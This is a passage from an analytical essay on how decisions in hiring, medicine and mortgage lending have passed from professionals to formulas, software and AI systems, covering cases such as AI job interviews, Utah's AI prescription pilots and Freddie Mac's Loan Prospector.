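| Reason | Mainly German sample | Mainly US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uses information that they can't or won't put into numbers | 35% | 18% |
| No rule is available | 30% | 16% |
| Colleagues or supervisors don't accept rules | 24% | 28% |
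| A rule plus own judgement works best | 21% | 23% |
| Doesn't believe a rule decides better | 20% | 25% |
| Professional duty to use own judgement | 16% | 23% |
| A rule restricts autonomy | 9% | 23% |
| A rule lowers professional status | 3% | 23% |
| A rule might be illegal | 0% | 7% |

Some of these obstacles are easy to remove. An employer with no formula can count the favourable facts. Psychologists in a Dutch focus group objected that an organisation may fill the same post only once or twice a year, too rarely to build a rule for it. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the employer can take weights from published research or ask several experts to set them. Interview impressions are harder to deal with, but an interviewer can score them, as the pathologists did with their biopsy slides.

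Colleagues' disapproval is harder to overcome, because a better formula doesn't reduce it. Neumann and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Nolan, Carter and Dalal, who found that using standardised hiring methods made people worry about what others would think of them. That worry made them fear for their professional status and reduced their willingness to use the methods. The fear is reasonable, because managers get credit for spotting a good candidate, but adding up scores shows that somebody cheaper could do the job. Few of the Germans admitted to worrying about status, but people may not want to give that reason in a survey.

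Autonomy matters separately from credit. Nolan and Highhouse found in 2014 that people were more willing to use a rule they had designed than one somebody else had prescribed. In other experiments, people accepted a formula more readily if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly, and the adjusted predictions were still better than unaided judgement. The firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since they gained from a test that managers were free to ignore and would probably have gained more if managers had ignored it less. An employer that wants its managers to use a formula at all may therefore have to accept some bad overrides.

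Highhouse, who has written about this resistance for years, observed that arguments for holistic assessment sometimes take on "a faith-based quality". That may be fair, but faith alone shouldn't be enough to sustain a practice through decades of competition. A better explanation is that competition puts little pressure on these decisions. At the rates worked out above, a formula would give a manager who fills five jobs a year two more good hires every five years, which nobody would notice. Even organisations large enough to notice may not look. One member of the Dutch focus groups had worked for a consultancy that assessed thousands of applicants a year and never checked how they later performed in the job.

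Hiring gives the competition argument only partial support, because competition between firms can't force out a bad method if nobody can tell that it is bad.

### Screening is a different decision

The 87% figure also includes some people who used rules for part of the decision. In the German sample, 18 of the 92 people most often began by removing every applicant below a cut-off, such as a minimum test score. Half of those 18 then chose among the remaining applicants by judgement, so the survey counted them as holistic decision-makers, even though the cut-offs had already decided most of the applications.

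Software has made this arrangement common. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), tells jobseekers that an employer's system may score their application and reject it if the score is below a set threshold, before a recruiter can review it. As in Oregon's psychology department, the score rules out applicants below the threshold and is only advisory for the rest.

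Employers may hand over hiring decisions without realising it. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but the ICO concluded that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The finding can't give a national rate, because the employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them. Still, volunteers are unlikely to be the most careless employers, and even many of them seem to have been wrong about who was deciding in their own firms.

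That confusion makes surveys of employers hard to use. Recent ones give wildly different answers:

- In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a 2026 survey, 65% of employers said that AI rejects some candidates before any human review, and 14% said it rejects more than half of them.
- In a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, which CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes, only 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. Another 19% said that AI screened out some candidates using rules set by humans.
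- HR Dive reports that among companies using AI, 35% reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage and 39% do so only at the start. HR Tech Feed, in *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process by 2026*, describes what seems to be the same survey as showing that three in four companies let AI reject people without human review.

The first two surveys come from companies that sell help with CVs and have an interest in worrying jobseekers, but the surveys' wording is a bigger problem. Rejecting someone on an AI's recommendation could mean that a recruiter read the file and agreed, or that nobody opened it. A manager who sets a minimum score may also feel that a human made the decision, even though nobody looked at the candidates it excluded. The surveys support the claim that rejection without review is widespread, but no single percentage is reliable enough to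 use in a forecasting model.

### Why volume changes the calculation

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job. Reading the applications at six minutes each takes 100 hours. The employer then interviews ten people, and the managers meet for two hours to choose one. Using a formula for the final choice would save at most those two hours, and would take away the work that managers most enjoy and get credit for. A cut-off that removes 800 applications before anyone reads them saves 80 hours of work that hardly anyone wants to do.

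Mistakes also harm the employer less at this stage. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants would be excellent and a crude filter rejects half of them, 50 are still left for one job. The 50 it rejected bear nearly all of the harm, and they can't tell whether a person or a program turned them down. But after a bad final choice, the managers have to work with the person they hired.

High application volumes also make it hard to give decisions back to people. Under the ICO's test, a tool supports decisions rather than making them only if a person decides whether each candidate goes forward. Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a law firm's blog, predicts that many employers with large numbers of applicants will find this impractical and will have to admit that their decisions are automated and add the safeguards that the law then requires.

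A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, made the scale visible. Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025) report in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* that Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate against older applicants, and has also made claims about race and disability. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. A June 2026 ruling on Workday's request to dismiss the case did not settle whether the tools discriminate.

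Law and the Workplace (2025) reports that Workday told the court its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. That total presumably includes many that a person read and turned down. But spending one minute on each would have taken a full-time worker more than 9,000 years.

Workday also argued that its system can't reject anyone automatically unless the employer takes part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If so, authority over these applicants is split between the company that designs the score and the employer that decides how to use it, which can make it hard to name the person who made a decision.

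### When AI holds the interview

Until recently, software could score an application but could not talk to the applicant. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI voice agent that interviews applicants, using 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with the AI agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and made the hiring decision.

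The firm's recruiters expected the AI to do worse, but 9.73% of the applicants assigned to it got an offer, against 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The extra offers don't seem to come from lower standards, because the AI group was also 17% more likely to be hired and still be working a month later, and a 2026 version of the paper reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired. However, a month is a short test, and Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the experiment ended.

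Applicants mostly didn't mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those who had the choice, 78% picked the AI, and only 5% of the people assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. These results may be specific to the job and the country, since Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 38% of candidates had dropped out of a hiring process because of an AI interview.

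*Better Together* (2025) describes two smaller experiments at a recruitment platform, where AI interviews helped recruiters decide whom to shortlist. People then interviewed the shortlisted candidates and chose the finalists, without knowing how each candidate had been shortlisted. Candidates shortlisted with the AI's help passed at rates 17.5 and 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from CVs alone, though both estimates are imprecise and the second could be due to chance.

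Kuncel and colleagues recommend that experts gather the information and a formula combine it. The firms in both studies did the reverse, using a machine to conduct interviews and leaving people to combine the information. Labour costs and status, not accuracy, explain this choice. Firms save labour by automating interviews, which take up most of a recruiter's day, and recruiters keep their status by making the decisions that define their job.

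Keeping the decision takes up recruiters' time. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in the Philippine experiment took about twice as long to review an interview the AI had held as one they had held themselves. About 90% of those reviews ended without an offer. To save time, an employer could let the software reject the weakest interviews unread, as many already do with applications, and its recruiters would still choose everyone it hired.

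## Medicine: from diagnostic formulas to AI prescribing

Since the early 1970s, doctors have had computer programs that could match or beat them at some diagnoses. They ignored most of these programs or treated the output as advice. A few programs got binding authority, usually over a narrow question where no specialist was available. As in hiring, accuracy explains little about which programs got that authority.

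### Abdominal pain and heart tracings

Sudden abdominal pain can mean appendicitis, a perforated ulcer or nothing serious, and a surgeon has to decide quickly whether to operate. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at Leeds built a program to help with the diagnosis. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates it to 1971 and counts it among the first such systems in clinical use. The program started from how common each illness had been among earlier patients, then adjusted the odds of each illness according to the new patient's symptoms.

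Suppose 30% of patients with this kind of pain have appendicitis, or odds of 3 to 7. If pain that moves to the lower right occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of the others, it is four times as common in appendicitis. A patient whose pain has moved this way therefore has odds of 12 to 7, or a 63% chance of appendicitis. A second symptom that is twice as common in appendicitis doubles the odds to 24 to 7, or 77%. The method treats symptoms as unrelated, so it can count the same evidence twice, but it gives the same result for the same symptoms at any hour.

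In *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), de Dombal and colleagues reported a trial with 304 patients. The program diagnosed 91.8% of cases correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The doctors' own diagnoses also improved during the trial. In a 1974 follow-up, the same group reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then rose back towards its old level after it ended.

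Adams and colleagues published a much larger test in 1986, with 16,737 patients at eight hospitals. The share of correct initial diagnoses rose from 46% to 65%, and deaths fell by 22%. The doctors had also started filling in a standard form and getting feedback on their results, so the gains can't all be credited to the program.

Even so, doctors only ever consulted the program, and few hospitals kept it. In 2012 *A hybrid decision support model to discover informative knowledge* still described computer diagnosis of abdominal pain as a problem that had challenged researchers for over 40 years. The program gave junior doctors extra work at the busiest moment, since somebody had to collect the symptoms in a fixed format and type them in, and it earned the hospital nothing. Scans later let surgeons see the appendix, and most of them probably preferred this to a calculated probability.

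Programs that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) were adopted much more widely despite being less accurate. Willems, Abreu-Lima and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases. The median program classified 69.7% correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3%. Hospitals still bought the programs, and a modern machine typically prints an interpretation on every tracing. A doctor should check that text, but in practice it is the default. Producing it also takes no extra effort, because the machine already has the signal.

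The same technology has binding authority in the defibrillators on the walls of airports and offices. The device reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and allows a shock only if its program finds a rhythm that a shock can treat. A bystander can't force a shock otherwise. Giving the device this authority didn't mean taking the decision away from cardiologists, because they aren't stationed in these places and waiting for one would usually be fatal.

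Formulas spread much less where a professional was already making the judgement. In 2009, 55 years after Meehl's book, Vrieze and Grove published a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, Meehl's own profession. Of these, 98% combined information in their heads and 31% used mechanical prediction. At most 2% could therefore have used formulas alone, so nearly all the psychologists who used formulas also used their own judgement.

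### Paying for a second look

Computer-aided detection spread fast in breast screening without a good record of accuracy. The software, which US regulators first approved in 1998, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram after the radiologist has looked at it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in the early 2000s. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton et al., 2013) found that the share of Medicare patients' screening mammograms that used it rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006.

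Evidence against computer-aided detection emerged while it was still spreading. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) followed 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the technology. Those seven then sent about 20% more women for biopsies, with no clear increase in the share of cancers they found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the technology and 87.3% without it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues put its cost at more than $400 million a year.

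Britain's screening programme had two people read each mammogram and paid no extra fee for using software to help. In a British trial that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, one reader with the software found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it found 87.7%. The software could have saved radiologists a great deal of time, but the screening service kept its two readers. Americans could charge a fee for adding the software to work they were already doing, while in Britain it would have had to replace one of the readers.

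Payment therefore increased the program's use but gave it no authority. The radiologist still made every decision, which is presumably one reason American radiologists accepted the marks so easily. A forecaster who counted mammograms with computer marks in 2006 would have seen what looked like one of the fastest handovers in medicine, although no woman's result depended on the program alone.

Newer systems take over part of the work. Sweden's MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, compared AI-supported mammogram screening with ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this group had 29% more cancers detected and 44% fewer readings. The system's decision about a second reader is close to binding, but at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

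### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, so doctors advise regular eye exams, which many patients miss. In 2018 US regulators cleared IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without an eye doctor interpreting them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year.

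The system's answer to that one question is normally binding. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. It therefore wrongly cleared about one in eight of the patients with more than mild disease, which is worse than a careful specialist might hope for but much better than no examination.

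Formal authority did not bring these systems many patients. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) reports 15,097 claims for AI screening for diabetic eye disease among some 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023. Five years after the first clearance, the systems had screened well under 1% of the more than 30 million Americans with diabetes, even if the database missed nine in ten screening claims.

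Insurers had no dedicated billing code for this kind of screening until 2021, and Medicare set a national price only in 2022, so the claims cover a period when payment was poor or new. But payment alone probably doesn't explain the gap with mammography. A radiology practice could add computer marks to images it was already taking, while a family doctor had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time in the visit for a test that most of their patients don't need. This case fits well with the delays outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

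### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors working alone correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Even the smallest of these gaps, 33 percentage points, is far larger than the typical advantage of the old formulas.

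All of these patients were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, explains how the hard cases work. The doctor or system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask questions, order tests and decide when to stop. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when asked. If the file doesn't contain a requested test, the model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" had hinted at which tests mattered. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the model's replies and thought eight might be problematic, though none gave away the diagnosis.

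MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. Each has one job: keeping a ranked list of possible illnesses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading theory, objecting to expensive tests, or checking the others' work. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model alone was right 78.6% of the time and ordered tests and visits worth $7,850 per case. Adding the panel kept accuracy about the same and cut the cost to $2,397. The human doctors spent $2,963 per case and were right 20% of the time. Most of the diagnostic skill therefore came from a general-purpose model that any doctor could have consulted.

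Unlike the experts and formulas in Meehl's comparison, the doctors and the AI had to choose which facts to collect, and the AI seems to be better at that too.

But the simulation makes the doctors look worse than they would in a hospital. A generalist would normally call a specialist about a baffling patient, which the study didn't allow. A simulated patient never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, and every published case has a definite answer, unlike many real visits. No one received treatment, so the scores can't show whether patients would have lived longer.

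MAI-DxO so far has none of the three grades of authority. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with doctors' independent assessments. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the aim as sorting patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. If the doctors do work independently, the study should produce better evidence than a trial in which they see the AI's answer first.

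### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has given AI systems with much easier tasks a route to binding authority. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive certain rules for companies testing AI. On 6 January 2026 the office made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but that Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

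A patient pays $4 and answers the AI's questions. The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. If it finds a problem, it passes the request to a doctor.

Doctronic had persuaded the state partly with its own data on 500 urgent care cases. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the two reached the same diagnosis in only four cases out of five, so their treatments must have matched in many cases where their diagnoses differed. Urgent care is also an odd test for prescription renewals, because it shows whether the AI can choose a treatment for a new complaint, while a renewal depends on noticing when an existing treatment is no longer right.

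The pilot has three phases, and a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal in the first. Sources disagree about how long that lasts. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, says that doctors will review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, says they will review the first 250 renewals of each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. With 20 classes, the second rule would mean 5,000 initial reviews instead of 250.

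In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's action | Reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Passed to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
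| Passed to a doctor | Thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

Working alone, the AI would have renewed the prescriptions in the second row. Those renewals wouldn't necessarily have been mistakes, since the doctor might have asked for a blood test and then renewed the drug anyway. But a 10% sample would include only six or seven of the 65.

The agreement rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also relied on facts the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. The state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work", which fairly describes an AI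 gaining real authority before it has formal authority.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office had no robust evidence yet that the service benefited patients, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

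### First prescriptions, in three stages

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes beyond renewals because Nolla Health's AI chooses a treatment for a patient who doesn't have one. The company says it is the first in the United States to do this. The AI can pick only from a short list of creams and gels. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

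Supervision becomes looser as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a doctor does | The AI's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | Advisory on paper, close to a default in practice |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | Default |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Binding for everyone outside the sample |

In the first stage, the doctor receives a finished prescription and only has to agree, so the AI's choice is the default. The larger change comes at patient 101, when prescriptions start taking effect without a person having decided the case. After patient 500, most prescriptions never reach a doctor. Neither change requires a new vote by a legislature or a company's application for new authority, because the original agreement already covers every step from the AI's choice being the default to its being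 binding.

This kind of staged release addresses an old problem. An institution wants proof that a system is safe before handing over a decision, but it can't get that proof without letting the system handle real cases. Doctors' training works in a similar way, with supervisors stepping back as the trainee gains experience. The stages also limit the harm from early errors, since a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it.

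How much the early stages can prove depends on how rare the important errors are. Suppose reviewers catch every serious error. The table gives the chance that they would see none, and so conclude that all was well:

| True rate of serious errors | None in 100 patients | None in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

Checking 500 patients is enough to expose a system that is often wrong, but would probably miss an error that harms one patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes would mean a rash or a wasted month. The same thresholds would be much less reassuring for the heart and diabetes drugs on Doctronic's list. If the reviewing doctors work as fast as the insurance doctors who signed denials in batches, even the first row is too optimistic.

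Weekly samples are useful for detecting when a system gets worse. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 50 prescriptions would contain at least one error in 92% of weeks. This matters because the first two stages tested a particular version of the software. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after its adoption without facing the original scrutiny again. An agreement could guard against this by requiring the system to return to the first stage after a major change.

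The thresholds are also based on the number of patients, not on time, so a popular service could pass all of them within weeks. Companies have a strong reason to hurry. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, which is more than Doctronic charges for a renewal. If doctors review only 10% of renewals, the average cost falls to 50 cents per renewal. At these prices, the business makes financial sense only once doctors stop checking most cases. The freight broker faced the same calculation with shipments.

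### What the doctors objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which disciplines the state's doctors, had no part in the first agreement with Doctronic. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. On this view, the AI's job isn't clerical even though it may not change a treatment, because leaving a dose alone can also be the wrong decision.

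The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed physician reviewing every refill. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it does not apply to the later phases, which the board had most reason to fear.

Officials made a better argument the next month. Critics wanted the AI to have access to each patient's health record from an in-person doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of such access against the information that people routinely have when they decide on renewals, which is the right comparison. Many human renewals are quick approvals between appointments, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects might well be more thorough. Still, the patient may not know about an abnormal blood test that the record would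 show.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the licensing board to support strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in *Health Affairs* that AI systems working like clinicians should have to meet common licensing standards. TechTarget, which describes that article, also reports that Mello is concerned the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries. Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI, but the insurance doesn't determine who is at fault.

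These objections are more substantial than wounded pride, one of the reasons Meehl listed for resistance to formulas, though professional interest surely plays some part. They also had less effect than such objections once did. A hospital could drop de Dombal's program because its surgeons didn't bother to use it, whereas Doctronic sells directly to patients and got its permission from an office outside the medical profession. The profession isn't united either. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's large health systems, have signed on to the experiment.

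Doctronic's agreement expires in January 2027, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the company's pilot was still in its first phase after the May results. If the pilot is still in that phase in January, Utah will know how often doctors agree with the AI, but it will have to decide whether to extend the agreement without knowing how patients fare when no doctor checks the AI's decisions.

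## Lending, trading, driving and software: where machines decide already

People have mostly kept the final say in parole, hiring and medicine. In some other fields, machines decide most ordinary cases without anyone approving each one. If competition forces firms to hand decisions to machines, slow firms in these fields should have lost business to faster ones. That is roughly what happened in share trading. In mortgage lending, which has better records, two large buyers of loans seem to have contributed more to the change than competition among lenders.

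### From the first credit scores to a general one

Before credit scoring, an underwriter (the employee who judges whether a loan is too risky) read each application and relied on experience and the lender's rules. Fair, Isaac and Company, now called FICO, sold its first scoring system in 1958. It worked much like a parole table, giving points for facts that had been associated with repayment in the past. A lender needed records of many old loans to build such a score, so early scoring suited large lenders with many similar customers.

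The first modern FICO score appeared in 1989, according to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen's *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. It used credit bureau records, so even a lender with no history of its own could buy it. Scoring then changed many kinds of consumer lending, especially credit cards. Credit scoring had taken three decades to reach a form any lender could use, even in a competitive business.

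The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes scores both as an aid to an underwriter's judgement and as the sole basis for some decisions. It also suggests that scoring increased competition, because lenders could use scores to find promising customers far from their branches and send them offers. Some of the competition therefore followed the handover and can't have caused it.

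### Freddie Mac's contest

Mortgage lenders resisted credit scoring for longer. Many doubted that a score designed for unsecured debts would predict default on a loan secured by a house. Their underwriters applied cut-offs, such as a limit on debt payments as a share of income, and used judgement when an application was strong in one respect and weak in another.

Some of the first mortgage underwriting programs imitated human underwriters. Countrywide, a large lender that had run short of underwriters during a rush of refinancing, began building one in 1991 by observing how its experts made decisions. Foote and colleagues call this approach a dead end because it copied human judgement without testing whether it was sound. Mortgage defaults are rare, so each underwriter saw too few to learn much from them.

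Freddie Mac worked from loan records instead. Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae are companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders, and they lose money when the loans they hold or guarantee fail. Freddie Mac's analysts condensed their results into a one-page worksheet for scoring each application in "risk units", and an application passed if it had 15 or fewer.

Suppose two borrowers each make a 10% down payment. The first has an excellent credit score (minus 16 units) but spends more than half their income on debt payments (plus 30), for a total of 14. The second has modest debts and a credit score of 640 (plus 17). The first passes and the second fails. An underwriter who applied the usual 36% limit on debt payments would probably have done the opposite. The worksheet gave debt payments less weight because defaults tend to follow a loss of income, and people who lose their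 jobs can't pay regardless of how much they owed before.

Freddie Mac then compared underwriters with the worksheet on about 1,000 loans it had already bought from one lender. Staff used the worksheet to score 700 of them in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Both methods approved about half of the loans, but not the same half. Over the next three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. Loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved.

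The company later ran two versions of its underwriting software on the same loans:

| Who or what chose | Share accepted | Serious late payment among accepted loans (whole sample = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 52% | 1.04 |
| 1995 software | 45% | About 0.2 |
| 2000 software | 87% | 0.70 |

This is better evidence than parole boards or employers can usually get, because Freddie Mac already owned every loan and could see what happened to the ones each method would have refused. The loans came from a single programme, and Freddie Mac's inspectors had flagged them as falling outside its guidelines, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary applications. But underwriters' experience should have helped most with difficult files like these.

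### How fast mortgages changed hands

In 1995 Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, and Fannie Mae released a rival program, Desktop Underwriter. A lender typed in the details of the borrower and the loan. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution", a human underwriter had to examine the application.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, collected the share of each company's purchases that had gone through its own software, as its annual reports gave it:

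| Year | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

The two companies' staff sometimes gave trade journals higher figures, including more than 75% for Freddie Mac in 1999. The shares levelled off at about 60% because both companies let some large lenders use other systems. With those systems included, software handled about two thirds of all US home mortgages by 2002, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Government-insured loans lagged behind. Inside Mortgage Finance puts the share at 29.9% in 2000 for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

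These figures count all loans run through the software, including those marked "caution", which still went to a person. If the 87% acceptance rate from Freddie Mac's sample applied to all the loans run through the software in 2000, the software alone would have approved about half of the loans the two companies bought. By this rough estimate, a large part of an important decision passed from people to software within about five years of the software's release.

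### Why lenders gave way

At first lenders had good reasons to wait. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, staff needed training, and the software didn't connect well with lenders' other systems. Neither company would accept the other's results, so a lender that wanted to sell to both had to pay twice. One lender told a trade journal that it loved Loan Prospector but found it "still not cost-effective".

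Use of underwriting software rose sharply in 1998, when homeowners rushed to refinance. Its main attraction was probably that lenders could handle many more applications with the same staff, instead of hiring large numbers of underwriters for work that might not last. Speed was probably a smaller attraction, since Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that early adopters shortened the time from application to closing by only three or four days.

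Competition played some part in the spread of automated underwriting. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reports Freddie Mac's estimate that widespread use of the software would save borrowers $2 billion a year in closing costs. A lender that ignored savings on that scale would have risked losing customers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also watched each other closely. Fannie Mae's early software mostly automated its existing manual rules, but by about 1997 it was applying statistical rules very similar to Freddie Mac's.

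The promise to buy the loan was probably more important. Lenders mostly chose the software of the company they already sold loans to, and a lender about to sell a loan had little reason to overrule an "accept". The companies that would bear the loss owned the data, wrote the rule and could promise to buy the loans it approved. Nobody in parole or hiring is in that position. Health insurers come closest, and Cigna used its control over payment in much the same way when it wrote the list that decided claims.

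Underwriters kept the harder cases. Some lenders ran every application through the software and had people review only those it didn't accept. In mortgages, the software's binding answer was an approval, whereas at Oregon and in many employers' screening systems it is a refusal. This is probably because a lender loses business when it turns away a good borrower, while an employer with hundreds of applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting one more. Fair-lending law also gives lenders a reason to be careful about refusals.

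### One rule for every lender

The software also moved decisions about lending standards. By 1996 Loan Prospector had accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took 72% of their income, twice the usual limit. The share of loans worth more than 2.5 times the borrower's income, which had averaged 22%, rose about two percentage points more at lenders that adopted Loan Prospector than at those that adopted Fannie Mae's early version. House prices then rose faster in areas where Loan Prospector's first users had a larger share of the market.

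Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that house prices in different counties moved together more closely when their lenders relied on the same system. When underwriters make different mistakes, many of those mistakes cancel out, but a shared system repeats the same mistake wherever it is used. The software's contribution to the housing boom of the 2000s is uncertain. Foote and colleagues attribute the boom to expectations of rising prices, while Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think the software may have played a role in its early stages.

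Banks and insurers are now adding AI agents to this arrangement. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Mills (2026) interviews Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for such decisions. Wehmeyer says firms often automate a narrow group of simple cases first and add more as the agent proves accurate, while people handle unusual ones. He warns that managers can raise the share of automated cases while the system approves bad loans, and he wants people to keep the authority to approve rule changes. That seems right, since a change to Loan Prospector's rules affected far more borrowers than any underwriter could.

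### Shares and missiles

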